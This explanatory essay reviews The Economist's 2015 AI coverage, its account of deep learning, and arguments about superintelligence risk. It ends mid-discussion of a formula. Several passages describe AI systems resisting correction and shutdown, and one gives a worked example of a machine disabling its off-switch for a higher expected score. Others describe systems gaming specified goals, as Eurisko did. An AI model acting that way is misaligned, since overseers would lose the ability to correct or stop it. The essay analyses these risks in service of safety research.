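# The Economist's May 2015 cover on artificial intelligence and its risks

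## What The Economist published and how it explained deep learning

On May 9th 2015 The Economist, a London weekly, put artificial intelligence (AI) on its cover. AI is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do things that require a mind when people do them, such as recognising a face or describing a scene. Technology companies were investing heavily in it, and several famous people, including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, had warned that it might one day threaten humanity. The Economist covered both developments under the line "Artificial intelligence: The promise and the peril".

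The Economist covered the subject in two articles. "The dawn of artificial intelligence" was the leader, an unsigned editorial giving The Economist's own opinion. "Rise of the machines" was the briefing, a longer article, also unsigned, that reports on and explains one subject. Its subtitle stated its conclusion, that AI scares people "excessively so". The briefing contains most of the technical explanation, while the leader has more on how societies should respond.

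Early readers liked the explanation. *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: Rise of the Machines"*, a blog post from the following week, recommended the briefing as a short, non-technical primer, mostly on deep learning. In *The Economist's curious articles on artificial intelligence*, Calum Chace, a writer on AI, called its account of deep learning "outstanding", though he thought the briefing's conclusion was weak.

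The boom that the briefing reported was largely a contest among a few companies to hire a small number of researchers. In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London start-up with a one-page website. Google declined to disclose the price, but *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014), an AFP news story, cited reports of $400m to $500m. USI's *Google acquires artificial intelligence start-up for 500 million dollars* (2014), a notice from the Swiss university where DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg took his doctorate, gives the higher figure and says that, according to analysts, Google had offered better terms than Facebook. Facebook had hired Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for images, and the Chinese search company Baidu had hired Andrew Ng of Stanford.

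### Tasks without rules

The briefing's explanation starts with tasks that people do easily but cannot put into rules. Almost anyone can tell a cat from a dog in a photograph, but nobody can write instructions, in terms of the brightness of individual pixels, that would let a computer do the same. In machine learning, the programmer instead writes a procedure that adjusts a program to fit examples, so nobody has to state the rules. The idea is nearly as old as AI itself. An essay in the London Review of Books (2016) identifies the best-known early case as the Perceptron, which Cornell built in 1957 to simulate a single neuron.

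A neural network consists of many simple units of that sort. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each number by the strength of the connection it came along, adds up the results and passes on a new number. Training changes the connection strengths. The units are arranged in layers, and a "deep" network has many layers. Science News Explores' *Machine learning includes deep learning and neural nets* explains that data usually move through the layers in one direction, with each layer processing what comes from below and passing the result to the layer above. In the briefing's version, the lowest layer receives pixels, the layers above it respond to edges, and higher layers respond to combinations of edges, up to whole faces.

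That is a fair description of DeepFace, the Facebook face-recognition system that The Economist used as a showpiece. *DeepFace* (Taigman, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes a nine-layer network whose first few layers detect simple edges and texture. The top layers relate features in distant parts of the face, such as the position and shape of the eyes and mouth. The network learned to detect these features without programmers specifying them.

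### Learning from labelled examples

Researchers ordinarily train a network on a large set of examples labelled with the right answers. Taigman and colleagues used a Facebook set of 4.4m photographs of 4,030 people, each labelled with the person's identity. For every photograph, the network outputs a probability for each of the 4,030 people, and the training procedure computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability given to the correct person. The penalty is close to zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows as *p* falls. The procedure then works backwards through the layers to find how each connection contributed to the penalty, and adjusts every connection slightly to reduce it. Training took three days and made fifteen passes through the photographs.

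The briefing explained that a network has to be tested on new photographs, because it could in principle do well on its training photographs by memorising them. Taigman and colleagues held back the most recent 5% of each person's pictures for the test, and the network named the wrong person 8.7% of the time. The error rose to 20.7% with only a tenth of the training photographs, and to 13.5% with three of the layers removed. Both results support the usual account of the boom's timing, which is that the idea of large networks was decades old, but they needed a great deal of data and computers fast enough to process it.

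The figure of about 97% in The Economist comes from a different test, which involves judging whether two photographs of celebrities from the web show the same person. Over 6,000 pairs, DeepFace was right 97.35% of the time and people 97.53%. The Economist's figure and its comparison with people are therefore correct, but judging a pair is easier than naming a face in a crowd. DeepFace's best score also required several networks working together. A single network, with no tuning to the celebrity photographs, reached 95.92%. The system also relied on older engineering methods, using a three-dimensional model to turn each face towards the camera before the network received it. Without any such alignment, accuracy fell to 87.9%.

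A training label can be a whole sentence instead of a name. The briefing described a Stanford system that writes captions for images. Karpathy and Li (2014), in *Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions*, trained it on photographs that each came with five sentences written by paid online workers. The largest of their three collections had 123,000 images. One network turns the picture into a list of numbers, and another then produces the sentence one word at a time. At each step, the second network uses the picture and the words so far to assign a probability to every word in its vocabulary. It stops when it produces an end-of-sentence marker.

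Karpathy and Li scored their system's captions by how much they overlapped with sentences that people had written for the same picture. On single words the system scored 62.5 out of 100, a real gain over the 48.0 scored by the crude method of copying the caption of the most similar training photograph. On the harder task of writing short descriptions of one region within a picture, it scored 35.2, while the agreement among people was 61.5. Karpathy and Li also reported that, at the setting which gave the best captions, 60% of the generated sentences already existed in the training data. One that did not was "man in black shirt is playing a guitar", but "man in black shirt" occurred there 20 times and the phrase about playing a guitar 60 times. Combining familiar phrases sensibly is more than copying, but a reader who saw only the successful examples could easily have taken it for something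 closer to understanding.

### Learning without labels

People have to write labels, which takes time, and the briefing went on to networks that learn without them. Its main example was the Google network that learned to pick out cats. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) describes how the network was trained on unlabelled stills, one from each of 10m YouTube videos. The network had to pass each image through its layers and rebuild it from the output, with a penalty that kept most units inactive most of the time. A network can do this well only if its units respond to things that recur in the pictures, and faces and cats recur often on YouTube. Training took three days on 1,000 machines.

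Afterwards the researchers looked for a unit that responded to faces. They ran the trained network on 37,000 test images, about a third of them faces, and measured how well each unit's output separated faces from everything else. The best unit was right 81.7% of the time, while answering "no face" to every image would have scored 64.8%. For cats the best unit reached 74.8%, against the same 64.8% for guessing. When Le and colleagues retrained the network without the pictures that contained faces, the best score on faces dropped to 72.5%, which is good evidence that the network had learned faces from the stills. But the cat detector was not very good, since it was wrong a quarter of the time, and the researchers needed labelled test images to find it.

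They then trained the network further, this time with labels, to sort photographs into about 22,000 categories. It got 15.8% right, compared with 9.3% for the best earlier result. The same network trained only with labels got 13.6%. By that reckoning, about a third of the improvement came from learning without labels, and the rest presumably came from the network's size and from training directly on pixels.

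The Economist wrote that researchers were simulating "billions" of neurons, but it seems to have mistaken a count of connections for a count of neurons. Le and colleagues counted 1 billion connections in the Google network, which they thought was perhaps one of the largest in existence. Each unit in its lowest layer took input from a patch of 18 by 18 pixels in three colours, so it had 972 connections. At that rate, a billion connections would serve roughly a million units. DeepFace had only about 120m connections. The error doesn't affect the explanation of deep learning, but it makes the networks sound about a thousand times closer to a brain in size than they were. Le and colleagues called their own network "tiny" compared with the human visual cortex, which by their estimate has a million times as many neurons and synapses.

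### Learning from a score

DeepMind's Atari player, the remaining example, used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error to obtain a high score or reward. An image classifier learns from right answers that people have supplied, but in a video game nobody supplies the right move for each moment, and a good move may raise the score only thousands of steps later. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) gave their program the screen pixels, the list of possible moves and the changes in the score, but no information about the rules.

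The network's job is to estimate a quantity called Q, the total future reward to expect from making a given move in a given situation. The correct values obey an equation:

Q\*(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q\*(s′, a′) ]

Here s is the current situation, a is the move, and r is the immediate reward. The next situation is s′, and the maximum is over the moves a′ available there. The factor γ makes later points count for less than immediate ones, and E is the average over chance outcomes. An untrained network's estimates do not satisfy the equation, and training adjusts its connections to narrow the gap between the two sides. During play the program usually takes the move with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one, to keep trying alternatives. It also stores its recent play and trains on random samples of it, because successive frames of a game are too similar to be much use in order.

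Mnih and colleagues tested their program on seven games. It beat earlier programs on six and an expert human player on three: Breakout (an average score of 168 against 31), Enduro and Pong. On Space Invaders it scored 581 against the human's 3,690, and on Seaquest 1,705 against 28,010. They attributed the failures to the long-term strategy these games require. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning, mistakenly reports human-level play on six games in 2013, which is the number on which the program beat earlier programs.

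By the time of the briefing, DeepMind had extended the work to 49 games. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) reported in *From Pixels to Actions* that the program beat earlier machine-learning methods on 43 of them. On more than half the games, it scored above 75% on a scale where random play is 0% and a professional games tester is 100%. In Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel at one end of the wall so that the ball bounces around behind the bricks and knocks them out from the back.

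The leader gave "Frogger" as an example of a game that computers could now play. If the writer meant DeepMind's program, this was a mistake. Frogger is not among the seven games DeepMind reported on in 2013, nor among the program's scores in *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a DeepMind paper from July 2015. The writer may have been thinking of Freeway, in which the player steers a chicken across a busy road, much as in Frogger. The program scored 25.8 at Freeway and the human 25.6.

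### Impressive, useful and narrow

The Economist used these cases to present AI as pattern recognition that was impressive and very valuable to business, but narrow. The briefing also warned, among other things, that specially made images could fool the networks and that the technology might put people out of work. The original papers support the point about narrowness. DeepFace could not write captions, the Stanford system could not play Pong, and even the Atari player was less general than it sounds, because DeepMind trained a new network for each game.

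But the program used the same learning procedure and settings for every game, as Kumaran and Hassabis stressed in February 2015. They called it a general-purpose learning agent and hoped that such technology would one day let people ask Google's app to plan a backpacking trip through Europe. The Economist judged the field mostly by what each trained system could do, and by that measure "narrow" was right. That measure is less reliable for predicting what the same methods might do with more data and larger computers. *Learning to Play* records that researchers had reported success in 57 arcade games by 2020.

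## The warnings of Bostrom, Musk and Hawking

Hawking, Musk and the others whom The Economist was answering worried about what might happen if researchers built general AI, meaning a system with the broad abilities of a human mind, and then something more intelligent. They did not object to existing programs that recognised faces or played Atari games.

### The original statements

The earliest warning appeared in the British newspaper The Independent on May 1st 2014. Hawking wrote it with two other physicists, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, and with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the field's standard textbook. Their article, *Stephen Hawking: 'Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence'*, started from a new science-fiction film. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last,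 "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". They argued that no physical law stops matter from computing better than a human brain, and that a machine with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve its own design. In their view, AI's effects depend in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on whether anyone can. The four complained that few people outside a few non-profit institutes were doing serious research on the problem.

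Hawking made the remark that opens The Economist's leader seven months later, on December 2nd, when asked about his speech equipment. Intel had built him a new system that used a basic form of AI to suggest his next words. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he said that such primitive AI had been very useful, but that "the development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". He expected a full AI to redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, while slow biological evolution would leave humans unable to compete. The BBC contrasted his view with that of Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who thought people would stay in charge for "a decently long time". But Carpenter also said that nobody could know whether a machine cleverer than people would help them, ignore them or destroy them.

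Musk, too, gave his warning in answer to a question, this one from the audience at a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on October 24th 2014. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), he guessed that AI was "probably" humanity's biggest existential threat, the most likely cause of human extinction or some equally permanent ruin. He then said he was increasingly inclined to favour regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international, and compared AI developers to the man in stories who summons a demon and is sure he can control it. That August he had recommended *Superintelligence*, a new book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes".

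Bill Gates answered questions on Reddit on January 28th 2015, and Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) covered the session the same day. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence is scary* prints the question about how much of an existential threat superintelligence would be. Gates put himself "in the camp that is concerned" and described two stages. Machines would first take over many jobs without being superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well. A few decades later, their intelligence would be strong enough to worry about. In the same session, he talked about a Microsoft project for an AI assistant.

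Lord Rees, an astrophysicist, was the mildest of the group. He had co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, whose advisers included Hawking and Musk. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, quotes what Rees wrote in the Evening Standard that January: "We don't know where the boundary lies between what may happen" and what will stay science fiction. Rees was admitting ignorance and giving a reason to study the subject more than he was predicting anything.

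Apart from the Independent article, these remarks were only a few sentences long and gave little of the reasoning behind their conclusions. Readers who wanted that reasoning had to read Bostrom's book, which Musk and Gates recommended.

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom uses "superintelligence" for intellects that greatly outperform the best human minds across many general areas of thought. Bostrom (2012) had already defended the first half of his argument in *The Superintelligent Will*. He called it the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at achieving goals, whatever they are, and a final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, Brundage (2015) gives the example of an agent as intelligent as Einstein whose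 final goal is to count the blades of grass in a yard. Such a person would be very strange, but the idea isn't contradictory, and the designers of a machine can combine knowledge, reasoning and goals as they like.

The orthogonality thesis challenges the hope that a sufficiently clever machine would see for itself that its goal was silly or cruel. As the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) reconstructs his argument, Bostrom replies that a designer could build a machine whose final goals are stable and override everything else. The thesis is a claim about which minds are possible, and by itself it gives no reason to think that dangerous ones are likely.

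Bostrom's next claim connects intelligence with danger more directly. An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps with another goal, and Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals would share several instrumental ones, including staying in operation, keeping their present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving their technology and acquiring resources. Neither a machine for counting grass nor a machine for curing cancer can finish its work if someone switches it off, and both could do more with more computers and energy. Each would also have a reason to keep its present goal, because it would judge any proposed change by that goal. If its owners wanted to turn the grass-counter into a lawn-waterer, it would count less grass afterwards, so it would have a reason to prevent the change.

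The argument then turns to speed. Bostrom modelled the growth of a system's intelligence, *I*, as the effort going into improving it, *O* (he called this "optimization power"), divided by the difficulty of further improvement, *R* ("recalcitrance"):

d*I*/d*t* = *O* / *R*

At first, human developers supply the effort (*O*) to improve the system. At what Bostrom called the crossover, the system starts doing most of this work itself, so *O* grows with its intelligence (*I*). If *O* is proportional to *I* and the difficulty of further improvement (*R*) stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If *R* also rises in proportion to *I*, intelligence grows at a constant rate. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate rise was a serious possibility, though he did not rule out a slow one. He argued that the difference between a village idiot and Einstein seems large to people but is probably small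 compared with the distance from Einstein to a superintelligence, so a machine might pass through the human range quickly. A project with a big enough lead might then be able to achieve its goals on a global scale, whatever they were.

The remaining difficulty is stating a goal correctly. Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, quotes two of Bostrom's examples. A machine with the goal "make us smile" might paralyse human faces into permanent smiles, and one with the goal "make us happy" might put electrodes into the pleasure centres of people's brains. Bostrom called such outcomes perverse instantiations, because they satisfy the stated goal in a way the programmers never intended. Much weaker programs have done similar things. Khatchadourian describes Eurisko, a program from 1981 that taught itself a naval war game and won a national tournament with thousands of small, immobile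 ships, most of them expendable. It won again the following year by sinking its own damaged ships.

With Eurisko, people could simply change the rules. A superintelligence with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to resist correction, because being corrected would keep it from reaching that goal. If the argument about speed is right, it might be able to resist before anyone noticed the mistake. Bostrom concluded that existential catastrophe was a "plausible default outcome" of rapid self-improvement.

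This argument requires a system that chooses actions for their effect on a goal, over a wide range of situations, and does so better than people can. The system need not be conscious or malicious. DeepMind's Atari player pursued a score, and no one supposed that it enjoyed the points. Agar, though a critic, agrees, and compares the machine to a person who sprays insecticide on ants in the kitchen without hating them.

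### The steps that critics doubted

Early critics focused on speed. Brundage, who found the book persuasive overall, thought it "hardly settles the issue" and collected three objections. The economist Robin Hanson argued that "intelligence" is a name for being good at many separate mental tasks, so there is no single place to improve it, and one project could not plausibly outrun the rest of the world. Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, found surprisingly little evidence that more funding makes a technology advance much faster, which casts doubt on the link between effort and progress in Bostrom's model. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, suspected that AI research might run into "a kind of wall" of exponentially growing complexity. In the equation, *R* would climb steeply, and the result might be computers as smart as people but with quicker access to knowledge.

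Bostrom's own statements on speed were more cautious than his reputation suggests. Bostrom (2015), in *A Difficult Topic*, said only that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would "most likely be quicker" than the step from existing AI to human level. He also told Khatchadourian that slow progress might give little warning, since a system at the level of a village idiot would alarm nobody even though it was nearly at the level of a genius. Gradual progress spread over many projects would weaken the case for catastrophe, though not the claims about goals, because people would have more chances to find bad goals in weak systems and correct them.

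Agar objected to treating a possible danger as a likely one. He granted that people could do little about a superintelligence that aimed to exterminate them, but denied that AI research was likely to produce one. Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, could name New Zealand's second-largest city but could not plan and make a trip there. Agar expected machines to gain the ability to act in the world gradually, which would give people ample protection. He compared the control problem, Bostrom's term for the task of governing what a superintelligence does, with extending the range of electric cars. In both cases, he argued, nobody had the solution yet, but existing trends showed where it would come from.

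Agar is right that orthogonality proves nothing about likelihood. The comparison with batteries is less convincing, because an engineer whose battery fails can build another, while Bostrom worried that a superintelligence might not allow a second attempt. He also feared that solving the control problem would take longer than building the AI, though he conceded in *A Difficult Topic* that there might be "some easy solution".

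Bostrom also considered building only "oracles", machines that answer questions and pursue no goals in the world. He was unsure that they would be safer, since a system working out a hard answer might contain "agent-like processes". Other researchers, including Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, thought AI too remote to be worth discussing. Bostrom accepted that nobody knew when it would arrive, but he wanted research to begin anyway, partly so that able people would already be in the field when the problem became clearer.

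### What The Economist's readers learned

Very little of this appeared in the two articles. The leader names Hawking, Musk and Gates but not Bostrom. The briefing names Musk, Bostrom and Rees but not Hawking, and introduces Bostrom as a philosopher who helped develop the notion of existential risk and who ranks AI with asteroid strikes and nuclear war. Neither article mentions his book. The omission matters most in the briefing, which ends by saying that computers will not transform the world, at least not yet, "for the reasons given by Mr Musk or Lord Rees". It had given no reasons from either man, only Musk's remark about a demon, his ranking of the threats, and the news that Rees's centre took AI seriously.

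The leader does better, because it fairly sums up the fear in one sentence, as the threat of autonomous machines with superhuman abilities and interests that conflict with those of humans. But it does not explain where the conflict would come from, and its example is misleading. It says nobody would want to buy a car "with its own ideas about where to go". Such a car has acquired desires of its own, whereas in Bostrom's examples the machine does what its makers asked, and the problem is what they asked for.

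The leader also reported Gates's two-stage answer only as a call to "beware" of AI. It recommended regulation, outside scrutiny and an off-switch for AI systems, but did not mention that Musk had suggested regulatory oversight in the speech about the demon. A reader could easily have concluded that the famous names had only expressed dread and that the practical proposals were all The Economist's.

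Such treatment was common at the time. Brundage complained of numerous opinion pieces that claimed to debunk Musk and Gates by pointing to the limits of existing AI. He wrote that these pieces missed the point, because those who were worried accepted that highly intelligent systems might be decades away, but thought making them safe was hard enough to justify starting research now.

### Whether insiders were worried

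The briefing contrasted these outsiders with the people working on AI. It said, "The insiders are not, by and large, fretting about being surpassed by their creations." It did not mention that many of the best-known insiders had signed an open letter about making AI safe four months earlier.

The letter came out of a conference in Puerto Rico on January 2nd–4th 2015, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group co-founded by Tegmark. Russell drafted it and signed first, according to the World Economic Forum's *The concerns of an artificial intelligence expert* (2015). CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), dated January 11th, reported more than 70 signatories, and the number had reached nearly 7,000 when AI Magazine printed the text that winter. The signatories included Hawking, Musk, Rees, Bostrom, all three founders of DeepMind, the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey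 Hinton and Bengio, and the president of the main professional association for AI researchers. The list in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) also includes Yann LeCun of Facebook and Chris Bishop of Microsoft, both of whom the briefing cites as authorities.

The letter they signed was moderate. It says that AI research is progressing steadily and that the potential benefits are huge. It recommends more research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", adding that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It proposes work in economics, law and philosophy, as well as computer security and formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a program behaves as specified. It does not use the words "superintelligence" or "extinction", and someone who cared only about reliable driverless cars could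 have signed it.

Some signatories were not alarmed. Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft, was the third person to sign. The Week's *Bill Gates* reports that, a few days before Gates's answer on Reddit, Horvitz said he "fundamentally" did not believe AI presented any great risks. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and also signed, called the fear of intelligent machines a "Frankenstein complex". Researchers apply for money for many reasons, so the roughly 300 research groups that had applied by the end of March for a share of Musk's $10m in safety grants may not all have been frightened.

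The briefing's remark was probably right about the general mood. Rodney Brooks and Andrew Ng, both of whom it cites, dismissed the danger outright, and Khatchadourian, reporting later that year, found that the people who said AI was not a problem "tend to work in artificial intelligence". But the remark left out a serious minority. Russell was as much an insider as anyone in the field, and he told Khatchadourian that, as far as he knew, nobody had proved that the problems Bostrom described were not real. Hinton, who worked part-time for Google, thought AI was decades away, but when Khatchadourian asked whether people could control it, he answered that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. The briefing also reported DeepMind's sale to Google and the rumoured price, but did not mention that DeepMind's founders had made it a condition of the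 sale that an ethics board would oversee the research as it came closer to general AI.

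## The argument that the fear was excessive, and the replies to it

The Economist never set out its reassurance as a single argument. The reasons are spread over the last third of the briefing and the second half of the leader, and there are five of them:

1. Existing AI systems have no goals and no awareness (the briefing, following Rodney Brooks).
2. General AI is a very long way off and may never be possible (the leader), though nothing known about the brain rules it out in principle (the briefing).
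3. There is little business case for machines with interests of their own (the leader).
4. Bureaucracies, markets and armies already have superhuman abilities and interests that differ from people's, and law restrains them (the leader).
5. Outside scrutiny and an off-switch can keep AI systems safe without compromising progress (the leader).

If the claims about goals and distance are wrong, the briefing gives no other reason for reassurance, whereas the leader also points to regulation.

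### 1. Machines without goals

Brooks, an AI pioneer then at a robotics firm in Boston, thought the word "intelligence" was confusing people. The briefing's writer gave the example of an image classifier, which may be "spookily accurate" but has no goals or motivations and is no more conscious of its own existence than a spreadsheet. *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, the blog post that recommended the briefing as a primer, quotes Andrew Ng as saying that software was becoming more intelligent but was not about to become sentient, and that fears of "evil killer robots" were overblown.

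The briefing cited a paper on optical illusions for computers as proof that AI programs match patterns blindly. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) took a well-known network that had learned from 1.3m photographs to sort pictures into 1,000 categories, and used a program to create images that would deceive it. The program altered images at random, showed each one to the network, and kept any that raised the network's confidence in some category above the previous best. The network was at least 99.99% confident that many of the resulting images showed familiar objects, although people could not recognise them.

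When the program built pictures out of regular patterns, the network's median confidence reached 88% after 5,000 rounds. The program had much less success with pictures resembling television static, which the briefing also mentioned. After 20,000 rounds the median was 22%, and the network reached at least 99% confidence in 45 of the 1,000 categories.

The patterned images usually contained something typical of the category. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish. Many images repeated one element, and deleting some of the copies often made the network slightly less confident. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that networks tend to learn an object's distinguishing parts rather than its overall structure. They also retrained networks that read handwritten digits, with the fooling images labelled as such, but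 new images fooled the retrained networks too.

So the briefing described these classifiers fairly. But the experiment shows that they were bad at recognising images, which has little to do with whether a machine could pursue a goal. If anything, the program that bred the images is closer to what worried Bostrom, because its only target was a high confidence score and it reached that target with images that depicted nothing.

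Within weeks of publication, Calum Chace objected to the briefing's conclusion that superintelligence was no cause for worry because computers of the time lacked volition and awareness. He joked that The Economist was better at forecasting the past than the future. One of the briefing's own examples also supports his objection. A few paragraphs before that conclusion, the briefing mentioned a program that learned to play "Space Invaders". That program, DeepMind's Atari player, had a goal, its score, in the only sense Bostrom's argument needs.

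Stuart Russell replied to arguments of this type that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, repeats the line in answer to people who said that an AI would resist shutdown only if someone programmed it to preserve itself. The robot has a reason to stay switched on because it can't finish its task otherwise, and the same is true of the machine that counts grass. Brooks was right about image classifiers, but neither he nor Ng had shown that a machine needs feelings or self-awareness to be dangerous.

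### 2. A distant or impossible machine

The two articles differed slightly on how remote superhuman machines were. The leader called them "a very long way off" and said they might never be possible, because after a century of research scientists were still far from understanding how a mind might be made, or even what one is. The briefing said that an artificial brain, or a different machine that does the same sort of thing, should be possible in principle, because no result in neuroscience suggests the brain is anything but a machine made of ordinary atoms. It added that building one in practice would be a very different matter.

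The leader argues that general AI is far away because nobody understands how the mind works. This reason is weak, because programmers can obtain an ability without understanding it. The briefing's own account of deep learning gives face recognition as an example.

The briefing also objected that AI researchers were not trying to build anything like a biological mind. It quoted the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who compared asking whether a computer can think to asking whether submarines can swim. But the worry was about what machines might do, and a submarine crosses the ocean whether or not we call its movement swimming. The briefing had already granted that a machine could do the work of a brain without looking like one.

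The remaining argument is that general AI was decades away. This was a reasonable belief in 2015, and many of the worried people shared it. But it is reassuring only if progress would be slow enough at the end for people to react. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to the subject from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that it might not be, since nothing makes progress stop or pause at the human level. It gives the example of the board game Go, in which programs went in about a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best.

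### 3. No market for a wilful machine

In its leader, The Economist doubted that anyone would profit from even limited general intelligence, "the sort that has interests and autonomy". It gave the example of a car, and thought buyers would want one that drives better than they do but not one with a will of its own.

This argument confuses the freedom to choose a goal with the freedom to choose how to reach it. A passenger wants to choose the destination but is glad to leave the steering, braking and perhaps the route to the car. The car is worth more if it can make more of those choices well. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), which applies the law of agency to AI, describes the same difficulty with human agents such as lawyers and company directors, whose incentives differ from those of the people who hire them. A client who tried to control every step would lose the benefit of hiring an agent.

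So the market could reward machines that decide how to carry out a task, even if no customer ever asked for one with its own goals. Instrumental goals such as staying switched on would arise because they help the machine complete its task, whether or not a customer wanted them. Google's purchase of DeepMind, which hoped to develop general-purpose learning, also suggested that companies expected to make money from more general systems.

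### 4. Bureaucracies, markets and armies

The most original argument in The Economist's leader was that people have been creating "autonomous entities with superhuman capacities and unaligned interests" for some time. Bureaucracies, markets and armies can do things individuals cannot, and can do great harm if people set them up badly. Societies cope by putting armies under civilian control, regulating markets and making bureaucracies accountable. The Economist concluded that planning for full AI "is easier than it seems" and that the parallels "should comfort the fearful".

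The comparison between AI and institutions has some merit. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* notes that a hospital can treat many more kinds of illness than any one person who works there. It suggests that studying institutions could help predict how AI systems behave, especially if people have already solved some problems of control in institutions, but accepts that the comparison may have limits. *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords*, an essay on the website Edge, calls corporations "sociopaths" that have done great damage and a great deal of good.

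A more recent version of the argument is less comforting. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats AI alignment as a problem of delegation, in which people can never fully specify what they want and a system's makers know more about it than the public does. On this view, perfect alignment is impossible, and societies need institutions that keep auditing and correcting AI systems. This supports the leader's call for scrutiny but gives little support to its claim that the job is easy.

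The fullest case against the parallel between corporations and superintelligences is *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. It argues that a corporation is superhuman only at work that can be divided among many people. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, but a company the size of Microsoft trying to win at Go in 2010 could have done little more than let its best player play. A corporation also can't think faster than its members or redesign their brains.

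Arbital also explains why law works on corporations. Their directors and employees are people with differing aims who fear prison. An executive who had a rival assassinated would bear the legal risk personally, while the company would get much of the benefit. Even a tobacco company's staff would refuse to help exterminate humanity. Every corporation also faces governments and competitors at least as clever as it is. A superintelligence might have no equals and might be able to run copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. The leader's remedies work by putting pressure on the people inside an institution, which a machine might not have.

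The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2018) objected to the way people use such comparisons in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, a reply to the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who had argued that Silicon Valley's fears about AI were really a picture of unrestrained capitalism. Alexander agreed that corporations and superintelligences would be alike in pursuing a goal while ignoring much of what people value. But he argued that fusion power plants would also have a lot in common with stars, and nobody concludes from this that fusion power will never exist. Some of his readers answered that Chiang was writing about capitalism and had not tried to prove AI safe. That defence does not apply to the leader, which did offer the comparison as a reason for comfort.

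Readers had doubts in 2015 as well. Chace called the leader's claim outlandish. The blog post *AI Is Already Powerful Enough To Make A Dramatic Difference* questioned whether institutions were "a perfect analogue". *AI regulation* (2015), a blog post from four days after the cover date, called the leader "silly" for making no attempt to define the regulatory structures or how anyone would enforce them. The omission matters even in a short editorial, because the leader had said that the planning would be easier than it seems and named no rule that would have made this believable.

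### 5. Scrutiny and an off-switch

The Economist proposed only one specific safeguard in its leader, an off-switch, which it thought necessary because designers cannot foresee every circumstance. Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer, had already spoken in a 1951 radio talk of keeping machines in a subservient position by "turning off the power at strategic moments".

An off-switch would have worked on any system the leader described, since the Atari-playing program could do nothing except move a joystick. The difficulty comes with a machine that can affect its own switch. Suppose it earns 10 points for finishing a task and nothing otherwise, and there is a 30% chance that someone will stop it first. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.7 × 10 = 7 points. If it can disable the switch but loses 1 point for doing so, its expected score is 10 − 1 = 9 points, so it disables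 the switch for the higher score, even though it has no fear of being turned off.

Designers could raise the penalty for avoiding shutdown. In this example any penalty above 3 points would be enough, because the machine's expected loss from interruption is 3 points. But they would have to attach the penalty to every way of avoiding shutdown, including misleading the person at the switch, and the leader's argument for a switch was that designers cannot foresee everything.

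Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a different solution: make the machine unsure what its user wants. Suppose a second machine assigns equal probability to its plan being worth +10 or −20 to the user. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan to the user, who will stop it only if it is bad.

| What the machine does | If the plan is good | If the plan is bad | Average |
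|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | +10 | −20 | −5 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lets the user decide | +10 | 0 | +5 |

This machine has a reason to keep its off-switch working, because the user's decision tells it something it wants to know. In general, if *U* is the plan's value to the user, the advantage of deferring over the next best choice is

Δ = min{ E[*U* | *U* > 0] · P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] · P(*U* < 0) }

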